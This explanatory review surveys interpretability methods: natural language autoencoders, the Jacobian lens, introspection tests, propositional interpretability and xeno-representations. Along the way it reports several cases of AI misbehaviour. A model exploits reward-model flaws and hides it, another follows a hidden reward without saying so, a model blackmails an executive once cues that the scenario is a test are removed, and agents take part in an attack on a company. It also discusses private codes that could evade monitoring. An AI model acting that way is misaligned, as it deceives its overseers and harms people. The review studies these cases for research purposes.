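The score compares two vectors, and nothing in it depends on whether a person could understand the text between them. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "river" wherever it now writes "fire", and the other way round, and the reconstructor made the same exchange when reading. Every reconstruction would come out as before. More generally, let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and π any reversible way of rewriting a text. Then

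R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so a verbaliser that writes in the code π, with a reconstructor that undoes it, gets exactly the same score. Even a perfect score can't distinguish a plain description from a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a version of this problem in early runs without the preparatory summaries, when some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising.

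The researchers checked the finished system for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording or order. But if the descriptions consistently used "river" to mean "fire" and "fire" to mean "river", that swap could survive all three changes. The best reason to doubt such a swap is that both networks began as copies of a model that uses the words normally, and were then trained on ordinary summaries.

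The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly stated that the text referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This error misleads a human reader, but it may help the reconstructor by indicating that the subject is Korean history. Consistent with this explanation, deleting false claims related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims.

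Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than others. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check a description such as "the model suspects a test".

Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description from the couplet that ends in "rabbit" and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed vectors from the old and new versions and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely.

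Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations, which made odd numbers much more common. Adding a random vector had less effect. Since "penalty" has no particular connection with odd numbers, the two networks seem to have used the description in roughly the sense a reader would give it. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

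The verbaliser can also draw on what it learned in training instead of the internal state it is meant to describe. One test used a model trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the networks that predict human ratings. Further training had taught the model to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Automated investigators with access to the descriptions often discovered this, and some descriptions even named the Oxford study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so the name could have come from its own training. The source doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find out what the model has learned, but it does matter to someone who wants to find out what was active at a particular moment.

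### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the verbaliser with a fixed calculation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The expression in brackets describes how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and position t would change the final activations at the same position or a later one, t′. The average E covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Without this averaging, a state might count as standing for "fire" only because it happened to lead to that word in one text. The lens then scores every token:

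lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U contains the tokens' output vectors, norm rescales the result, and softmax converts scores into probabilities.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and scores the earlier activations directly, as *Contrastive Projection* did with "bank". This fails if later layers rearrange the numbers. Suppose the activations at a middle layer are (3, 1), and the later layers usually swap the two numbers. With the output vectors from the river bank example, (1, 0) for "eroded" and (0, 1) for "lent", the logit lens gives "eroded" 3 and "lent" 1. The Jacobian lens first turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so it correctly scores "lent" higher.

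The method gives one direction in activation space for each token. The J-space is the set of all activation patterns formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once in the layers from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Together they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

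The lens can pick up a concept the model is using but not writing. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

### What changing the J-space does

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They separated a concept's vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then exchanged one part or the other for the matching part of a different concept. These were the success rates:

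| Test | J-space part exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The model thinks of an item and names it; the new item reaches its five most probable answers | 59% | 5% |
| The model answers a question with an unstated middle step; its answer changes to fit the new step | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance in the first test and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the second. When the researchers stopped the rest of the vector from bringing the concept back into the J-space at later layers, the 28 per cent figure fell to 6 per cent.

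The naming test is less surprising, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The other test replaces a concept that the model uses to reach its answer. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to 6. So the J-space contains steps in working out an answer, as well as words the model is about to say.

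If less than a tenth of the variance can determine an answer, as in these results, a natural language autoencoder's description could score 0.7 and still omit something important.

The J-space does not contain everything the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's output in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

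Information can also guide the model without the lens showing it. When the model continued a passage whose lines were of equal width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how long the lines were. The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step then fell to near zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts.

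In a test scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". After researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The words in the lens therefore reflected something that influenced the model's choice. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does. A readout with no worrying words is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

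The lens also describes everything with single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to name can appear only indirectly, through related words. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers may be able to locate a state and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents, and no list of existing words would solve that.

The "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for reasoning and speech. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after discussing it with one of its researchers while the work was still changing. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a similarity of function and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's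 *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, agrees that the results don't settle that question.

### Asking the model about its own states

One could also ask the model what it is thinking. Its answer might only imitate what people say about their thoughts, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put known concepts into the activations and tested whether the model could report them. He counts a report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

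1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The model did not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
4. The model first represents the fact that it is in that state, and the report comes from this representation.

The last condition excludes a simple case. If researchers make the word "love" more likely and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of that change. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, because answering yes requires more than producing the injected word. He admits that this is only indirect evidence for the last condition.

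He made a vector for each word from the model's activations after the request "Tell me about" that word, using a method otherwise much like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used for their emotion vectors. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added a word's vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted an answer as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming it, and named it correctly.

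Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey also checked several other explanations:

- The vectors might make the model say yes to anything. He injected them during unrelated yes-or-no questions, and it gave no more affirmative answers than before.
- The model might claim a detection just to get a chance to talk about the concept. He invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18 per cent.
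- Any disturbance might work as well as a concept. Random vectors needed to be much stronger, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

When the model did detect a random vector, the words it named followed no clear pattern. Detecting a change may therefore be a separate ability from identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also treats detection as independent of the injected thought's content.

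The model's failures were often obvious. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. The model also seems to have needed a warning that a thought might be injected. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

He also tested whether a model can tell which words it meant to say. He inserted "bread" into its answer where the word made no sense, and on the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently used those earlier activations to judge, which is some evidence that it keeps track of what it was about to say. But it was also claiming an intention he had planted, so a report can depend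 on an internal state and still be wrong about where a word came from.

A model's answers may also deny states that the model could report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into earlier parts of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model's answers denied any injection, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised reported detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

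The model's reports also contained more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, an increase from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) if all nine were equally common, so the model was still far from reliable.

The J-space may explain how models name an injected concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. Disabling these heads cut the model's rate of reporting injected concepts from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not lower it. The experiment seems to have used answers that already began with a claim to have detected a concept, so it is better evidence of how the model names a concept than of how it detects one.

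In these experiments, researchers knew the right answer because they had injected the concept themselves. A model that can sometimes name "bread" might still be unable to report a goal it acquired in training, and researchers would have no injected vector to check that report against.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

All these methods are better at identifying the subject of a model's internal state than the model's attitude toward that subject. Suppose a model monitors an office building at night. It reads the alarms, chats with the guard and can call the fire brigade. If a feature labeled "fire" becomes active, the model might believe there is a fire, fear that one could start, or be imagining one for a story the guard asked for.

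Philosophers call belief, fear and desire propositional attitudes because each is a relation to a proposition, such as the proposition that the building is on fire. Chalmers argues that researchers need to find these attitudes in models, and calls this aim propositional interpretability. Researchers can't identify a proposition from the active concepts alone, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents "Don't kill humans". They also need to identify the attitude, because a model could represent that a war has started as something it believes or something it wants.

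He proposes a "thought log" that would record a system's main attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move will win with a probability of 0.8, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. Ideally, it would also record the reasons for each attitude.

According to Chalmers, most theories of what a state represents appeal to the information it carries, the use the system makes of it, or both. In the office building, these would separate the possibilities as follows:

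| Attitude | What would bring it about | What it would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Believes there is a fire | Smoke alarms that the model treats as reliable | It calls the fire brigade, and stops if it learns that the alarms are faulty |
| Fears a fire | Signs of danger, such as a heater left on | It asks the guard to check, but reports no fire |
| Imagines a fire | The guard's request for a story | It describes the flames and calls nobody |

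The label "fire" would fit all three rows. The Jacobian lens might add "fictional", but the two words together wouldn't show whether the fire is fictional or the model has mistaken a real alarm for a test. A natural language autoencoder could produce "the model believes the building is on fire", but that description could be made up. Strengthening the feature would probably make the model talk about fire in all three cases. A better test would keep the word "fire" in the text but change a circumstance from the middle column, such as whether the alarms work. If the model then stopped calling for help, its calls had depended on something like a belief.

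Researchers can already find some belief-like states. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They used its activations to train a simple second program, called a probe, to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations to represent the other colour, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The method worked because the researchers could train the probe on the true position of every piece. In most real situations, nobody has such a complete record of the facts.

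A log also has to include which concepts belong together. The same four concepts would be active whether Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France or the other way round. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers also discusses, combined probes for names and countries with a probe that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of kinds the researchers chose beforehand.

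Goals are harder to put into words than beliefs. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals without independent information about the system's goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it can be incomplete or wrong about what led to an action.

Chalmers argues that we can log a language model's beliefs and desires in a loose sense of those words, even if it has none in the strict sense. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and we can predict what it will do without deciding whether it has a mind.

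He suggests that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. So we can infer a goal from an action only if we also know the beliefs behind it. If the model calls the fire brigade, it may believe there is a fire and want to save the building, or it may believe there is no fire and want the guard to leave.

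## Distinctions a model may use that people have no concept for

All the methods for putting a model's internal states into words depend on people having suitable words. It may be hard to tell whether a model believes there is a fire or only imagines one, but we understand "fire", "believe" and "imagine". A model might also use a distinction that people have no concept for. Pierucci and colleagues call such a distinction a xeno-representation, and argued in September 2026 that researchers should search for them directly.

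They distinguish this possibility from other ways a machine can be strange. A machine may have greater abilities than ours, goals we don't want it to have, or ideas that no scientist was likely to think of. In each case, we could still understand what the machine was doing if somebody explained it.

### What M, H and X contain

Pierucci and colleagues define three sets:

- M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
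- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own.
- X = M \ H contains the rest, which are the xeno-representations.

Suppose a small model uses four distinctions: singular and plural, polite and rude, true and false, and one that groups certain proofs with certain tunes for no reason anyone can find. The first three belong to H and the last to X. Human concepts that the model doesn't use are in none of the sets.

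People can have a concept for a distinction even if their language has no word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English uses "blue" for both, but English speakers can still see the difference. Pierucci and colleagues don't say how good a match has to be to count as adequate.

The definition also doesn't specify whether people lack the concept only for now or could never acquire it. If people learned what the proofs and tunes had in common, the distinction would move from X to H. In Bennett's worst case, a goal is made of distinctions that human bodies can't register, so people could not learn them in this way.

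### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Researchers can locate a representation before they know what it represents. For example, they may find a direction in a model's activations and record which texts activate it and what the model does when they strengthen it, without being able to say what those texts have in common. Biologists are in a similar position with animal sounds. A program called TweetyBERT learned to pick out notes, syllables and phrases in recordings of canary song without human labels, and finding these units didn't require knowing what they communicate.

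According to Pierucci and colleagues, a candidate xeno-representation must pass three tests:

1. Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Methods for interpreting it give weak or conflicting answers, although the representation itself remains stable.

For the second test, researchers have to compare the change with random changes of similar size, because any large disturbance can alter a model's output. They should also look for candidate directions in one set of data and test them in another. Otherwise, someone who tried thousands would find a few with striking effects by chance.

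A failed intervention doesn't prove that a model makes no use of a representation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied a common method that adds the same vector to a model's activations each time. It used 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality, on which earlier work had found the method effective for some behaviours and not others. The method worked more reliably when the activations for examples with and without a behaviour were well separated along the vector's direction. A model could therefore use a representation that has no simple direction, even if adding a single vector fails to change the model's behaviour as intended.

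The third test is the weakest. A representation may have no good label because the labelling methods are poor, or because it is a mixture of familiar things. Suppose direction 4,217 combines a feature for weddings with one for Linux. It would be stable, changing it would affect the text, and no single label would fit, but researchers could explain it by separating the two features. Pierucci and colleagues suggest checking whether independent methods find the same structure, which helps only if the methods don't all make the same mistake.

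### The hypothetical examples

Pierucci and colleagues have not found a xeno-representation in any model. They state that their examples are hypothetical.

One example starts with two representations, z_A for love and z_B for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Any point on the line between them has the form

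z(α) = (1 − α)z_A + αz_B

with α between 0 and 1. People have no concept for the point halfway. Pierucci and colleagues accept that its existence means nothing by itself, and ask whether moving along the line would change a model's writing in a steady and repeatable way. Even if it did, the text might just contain less about love and more about logic. The halfway point would be interesting only if it had an effect that nobody could predict from the two ends.

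Another invented example, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a particular spelling feature. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that people could describe this regularity completely, so by their own definition it would belong to H. Another hypothetical feature responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "A revised expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might group them by something more precise. This is a more plausible candidate for a distinction people have no concept for, although they might learn it from enough examples.

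### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. It compares the sizes of two infinite sets:

1. Let Z be the set of possible internal states, which the argument treats as infinite.
2. Any property of these states corresponds to a subset of Z, containing the states that have the property.
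3. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. We can list all such strings in order of length, so there are only countably many.
4. By a theorem of Georg Cantor, no such list can include every subset of an infinite set.
5. So some properties of the states have no finite description.

To see why the fourth step holds, suppose we have an infinite list of different states z₁, z₂, z₃, … and a list of all the describable subsets D₁, D₂, D₃, …. We can form a new set that contains each zₙ exactly when Dₙ does not. This set differs from every Dₙ in whether it contains zₙ, so it isn't on the list of describable subsets.

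The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that a trained model uses any of the undescribable subsets. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave the question to experiment. The same argument would apply to an idealised thermometer, because its possible temperatures also have undescribable subsets.

A stronger objection follows from the tests themselves. To pass the first test, a candidate needs a procedure that detects it, such as "measure direction 4,217 and see whether it exceeds 3". That procedure is a finite description of the subset of states it picks out, so any xeno-representation researchers could find this way would be describable in the argument's sense. The undescribable subsets are exactly those that no such procedure could identify.

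A real network also stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. If there are N states, there are 2^N subsets, and in principle a person can describe any of them by listing its members. The remaining obstacle is the length of the description. For example, ten artificial neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states and therefore 2^1,024 subsets of those states. Fewer than one in a thousand of these subsets could have a description shorter than 1,014 binary digits, because there are too few strings that short.

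However, most of these subsets are useless to a network. A neuron that switches on when a weighted sum of the ten values passes a threshold can separate the states in fewer than 2^100 ways, each described by ten weights and a threshold. The architecture excludes nearly all the complicated subsets before training begins.

A large network could still use distinctions whose shortest accurate description is too long for a person to hold in mind. The network's parameters are a finite description of these distinctions, but nobody could read and understand billions of parameters. This is a more realistic worry than subsets that can't be described at all, and we can't determine by counting how often it happens.

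### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that a machine can use distinctions unfamiliar to people comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in its network that people might not have:

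1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in strength by 75 Elo points, and chose positions where the two preferred different moves.
2. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded its activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred and z⁻ along worse ones. They then looked for a vector v with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step (or the reverse, if the plan was to avoid something), keeping most entries of v at zero.
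3. They tested whether example positions for a vector could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.
4. They kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations for AlphaZero's games than from activations for human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

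About 17 in every thousand vectors would pass both filters. The last step shows that a vector fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. Since both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, this doesn't directly measure what grandmasters understand or prove that the concepts are new to people.

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

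| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That is too small if it measures the variation between concepts. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, not seven. It is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

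Another possible explanation for the grandmasters' improvement is that they only learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, it improved more from the concept examples than a copy did from random positions. The human study had no such comparison. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the gain came from the particular concept.

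One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game.

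We can follow each step of this plan in ordinary chess terms, but it is harder to say what the plan shares with the other examples of the same concept. Schut and colleagues admit that the exact connection isn't immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, which suggests that people can begin to learn a distinction from examples before anyone can put it into words.

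AlphaZero's goal was never in doubt, though, so unfamiliar distinctions can serve a completely familiar goal.

### Image patterns that people hardly notice

Experts could study the examples used in the AlphaZero experiments, but looking at examples hardly helps with some of the patterns that image classifiers use. A slight change to a photograph of a dog, invisible to most people, can make a classifier call it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier was responding to patterns that really do help to identify cats. Researchers had long tended to regard such mistakes as faults in the classifier.

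Researchers altered each training picture so that an existing classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

With new classes chosen at random, the classifier got 63 per cent right. In a harder version, all the images in a class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The classifier still got 44 per cent right. The faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

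Later work weakened this example in two ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, so the patterns may have more to do with one kind of training than with cats. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, so the patterns have some effect on human vision too.

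Even so, these patterns are closer to Bennett's worst case than the chess concepts are, because people can barely perceive them. An instrument can measure the pixels, but measurements alone don't give us a useful way to see the difference the classifier detects. However, Ilyas and colleagues studied image classifiers, and a language model that learns from human writing may have less use for patterns that the writers never noticed.

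### Codes that develop between agents

Agents trained together can also develop codes that people find hard to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Kottur and colleagues in which agents using such codes performed almost perfectly.

In a simplified version of such a task, one agent has to tell another which of 64 objects it sees. The objects are all the combinations of four colours, four shapes and four styles. If the agents have 64 symbols, they can give each object its own, so that no symbol means "red" or "square". An observer would find the messages baffling at first, but could decode all of them with a table of symbols and objects, because the objects are familiar.

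Codes can also drift from human language. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that communicated in human language, then rewarded them for success at a non-linguistic task. The agents' messages still helped them but moved away from ordinary usage, unless further training kept the messages grammatical and tied to their usual meanings.

Neither of these experiments shows that the agents had concepts people lack. Ohmer and colleagues come closer by showing that communication changes how agents represent what they see. Agents whose code divided objects by certain attributes came to represent those attributes more strongly, and their internal representations became more alike. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that prolonged joint training could produce shared distinctions that help agents cooperate but have no human counterpart. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it happening.

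Large groups of agents can be hard to follow even when they don't use a private code. In a 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Pierucci and colleagues report that the amount of material hindered the investigators.

### Coining words for a model's concepts

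In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose naming any unfamiliar concepts a model uses. They argue that familiar labels make us overlook differences between a model's concepts and our own. For example, when OpenAI found a single neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, researchers called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from human ideas of sentiment.

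Researchers also add new words to the model. Each new word has its own vector, and training adjusts only that vector. They trained one word to control the length of an answer and another to produce more varied answers. A third, "good_M", stands for the model's own idea of a good answer. Researchers can ask the model for a good_M answer and study what it writes to learn how its standard differs from theirs.

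Hewitt and colleagues point out that a name makes a concept easier to refer to but doesn't explain it. They also accept that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept. They argue for new words because long descriptions are impractical. For example, it would be impractical to describe a house in full every time you mentioned one, and the word "house" also combines with other words, as in "houseboat". So their argument, too, is more about the length of descriptions than about what people can understand.

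In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words. They tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. This is a small but direct sign that a model can connect words in ways people don't. It also means an explanation can pass the test without making sense to a person, which is a weakness of the test.

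### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers expect capable machines to share most of our concepts because the world itself favours those concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and set out a plan to test it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gas illustrates his argument:

1. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but most details of their movement make no difference to anything far away.
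2. A few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, contain nearly everything that matters at a distance.
3. Any agent that needs to predict or control distant things benefits from tracking these summaries.
4. So different kinds of mind should learn roughly the same ones.

Trees, cars and people might be natural summaries in the same way.

Wentworth and David Lorell give a mathematical version in *Natural Latents* (2025). A hidden variable is a natural latent of several observations if it meets two conditions. First, once we know the variable, knowing some of the observations doesn't help us predict the others. Second, we can still work out the variable if any one observation is missing. Suppose someone flips a biased coin a thousand times and divides the results into two halves. If we know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other. We can also estimate the bias to within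 a few percentage points from either half, so the bias is approximately a natural latent of the two halves.

Suppose another agent makes the same predictions about the coin but uses different hidden variables. If its variables also account for everything the two halves have in common, they must contain the bias, because both halves reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these conditions, the first agent's variable is a function of the second agent's variables, so the two agents' concepts are translatable.

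Under the theorem, an agent can still represent things that aren't natural latents. A model could share our concept of temperature and still have thousands of other distinctions that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't show that "harm" or "help" is a natural latent. The meanings of these words depend partly on what people care about, which another kind of mind might have no reason to track. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's earlier work, criticised the programme for leaving several of its main claims unproven.

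Language models are a poor test of the hypothesis because they could pick up our concepts from the human text they learn from. AlphaZero is a better test. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This is good evidence that two very different learners can arrive at the same concepts. But AlphaZero and human players share the rules and goal of chess, so the result is weaker evidence about agents with different goals.

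In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another chess network, with 270 million parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activations at different layers. The classifiers were up to about 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but usually only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers develop "alien representations".

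Accuracy could also fall without alien concepts. The early layers are close to the description of the board, which is enough to work out whether a position contains a concept. The later layers produce a move and may discard information that is no longer needed. To show that unfamiliar concepts had replaced the human ones, researchers would have to find those concepts and change the network's moves by intervening on them.

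Similarity between models, such as the growing similarity between language and vision models, isn't enough to support the hypothesis either. Pictures altered to fool one image classifier often fool others, which suggests that many networks rely on the same patterns, even though people hardly notice them.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that models will keep getting closer to human concepts as they grow. They think the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people but will widen as machines surpass us. That is possible, but better performance doesn't always require new concepts. Schut and colleagues note that a program can become superhuman through computing power alone, for instance by examining more continuations than a person could. Similarly, a pocket calculator multiplies faster than we do without using any concept we lack.

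### Do researchers find only what they look for?

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in language models, which is puzzling if models can also have unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle to the Fermi paradox. They suggest that researchers may find familiar concepts more because of how they search than because of what models contain.

Some methods for studying language models are limited by the concepts people already have. To train a probe for truthfulness, a researcher needs examples labelled true and false, so the probe can't discover a distinction that nobody has thought of. The Jacobian lens can't give an exact name to a concept that has no word. Sparse autoencoders find features without human labels, but researchers usually publish the features they can name.

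We can't count every feature without a clear label as a xeno-representation. Some may be autoencoder errors or mixtures of several features, and others may need a better description. Biased searching explains why we might have missed unfamiliar concepts, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The concern about bias is also weaker for some findings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes an additional method that used no human labels and still found several factors that people could interpret, though people had to decide which factors made sense.

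Researchers could get a better idea of how much they are missing by replacing every feature that lacks a reliable label with its average value and measuring how well the model still works. If the share of problems it solved fell from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, the unlabelled features would matter for a large share of its success. Some of them might have ordinary meanings that nobody had found yet, so the drop would not directly measure how much the model relies on distinctions people have no concept for. But it would show researchers where to look. If the drop shrank to almost nothing as labels improved, such distinctions would explain little of the model's success on those problems.

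## Whether a model's goals can be read from what it does and says

A goal can be hard to identify even when it is a familiar one. Suppose a father plays chess with his young daughter. He ignores her unprotected queen, passes up a checkmate and loses. Someone who sees only the moves can't tell whether he played badly or lost on purpose. It is similarly hard to tell whether a chatbot that flatters its users is trying to please them or is trying to inform them and doing it badly.

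### One behaviour, many goals

Observing more of an agent's behaviour would not help to determine what it wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to work out which planner and reward function produced it, and many pairs satisfy p(R) = π.

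Suppose the father only ever faces two situations, one where he could take the queen and one where he could give checkmate. In both he moves a pawn instead. These pairs all fit:

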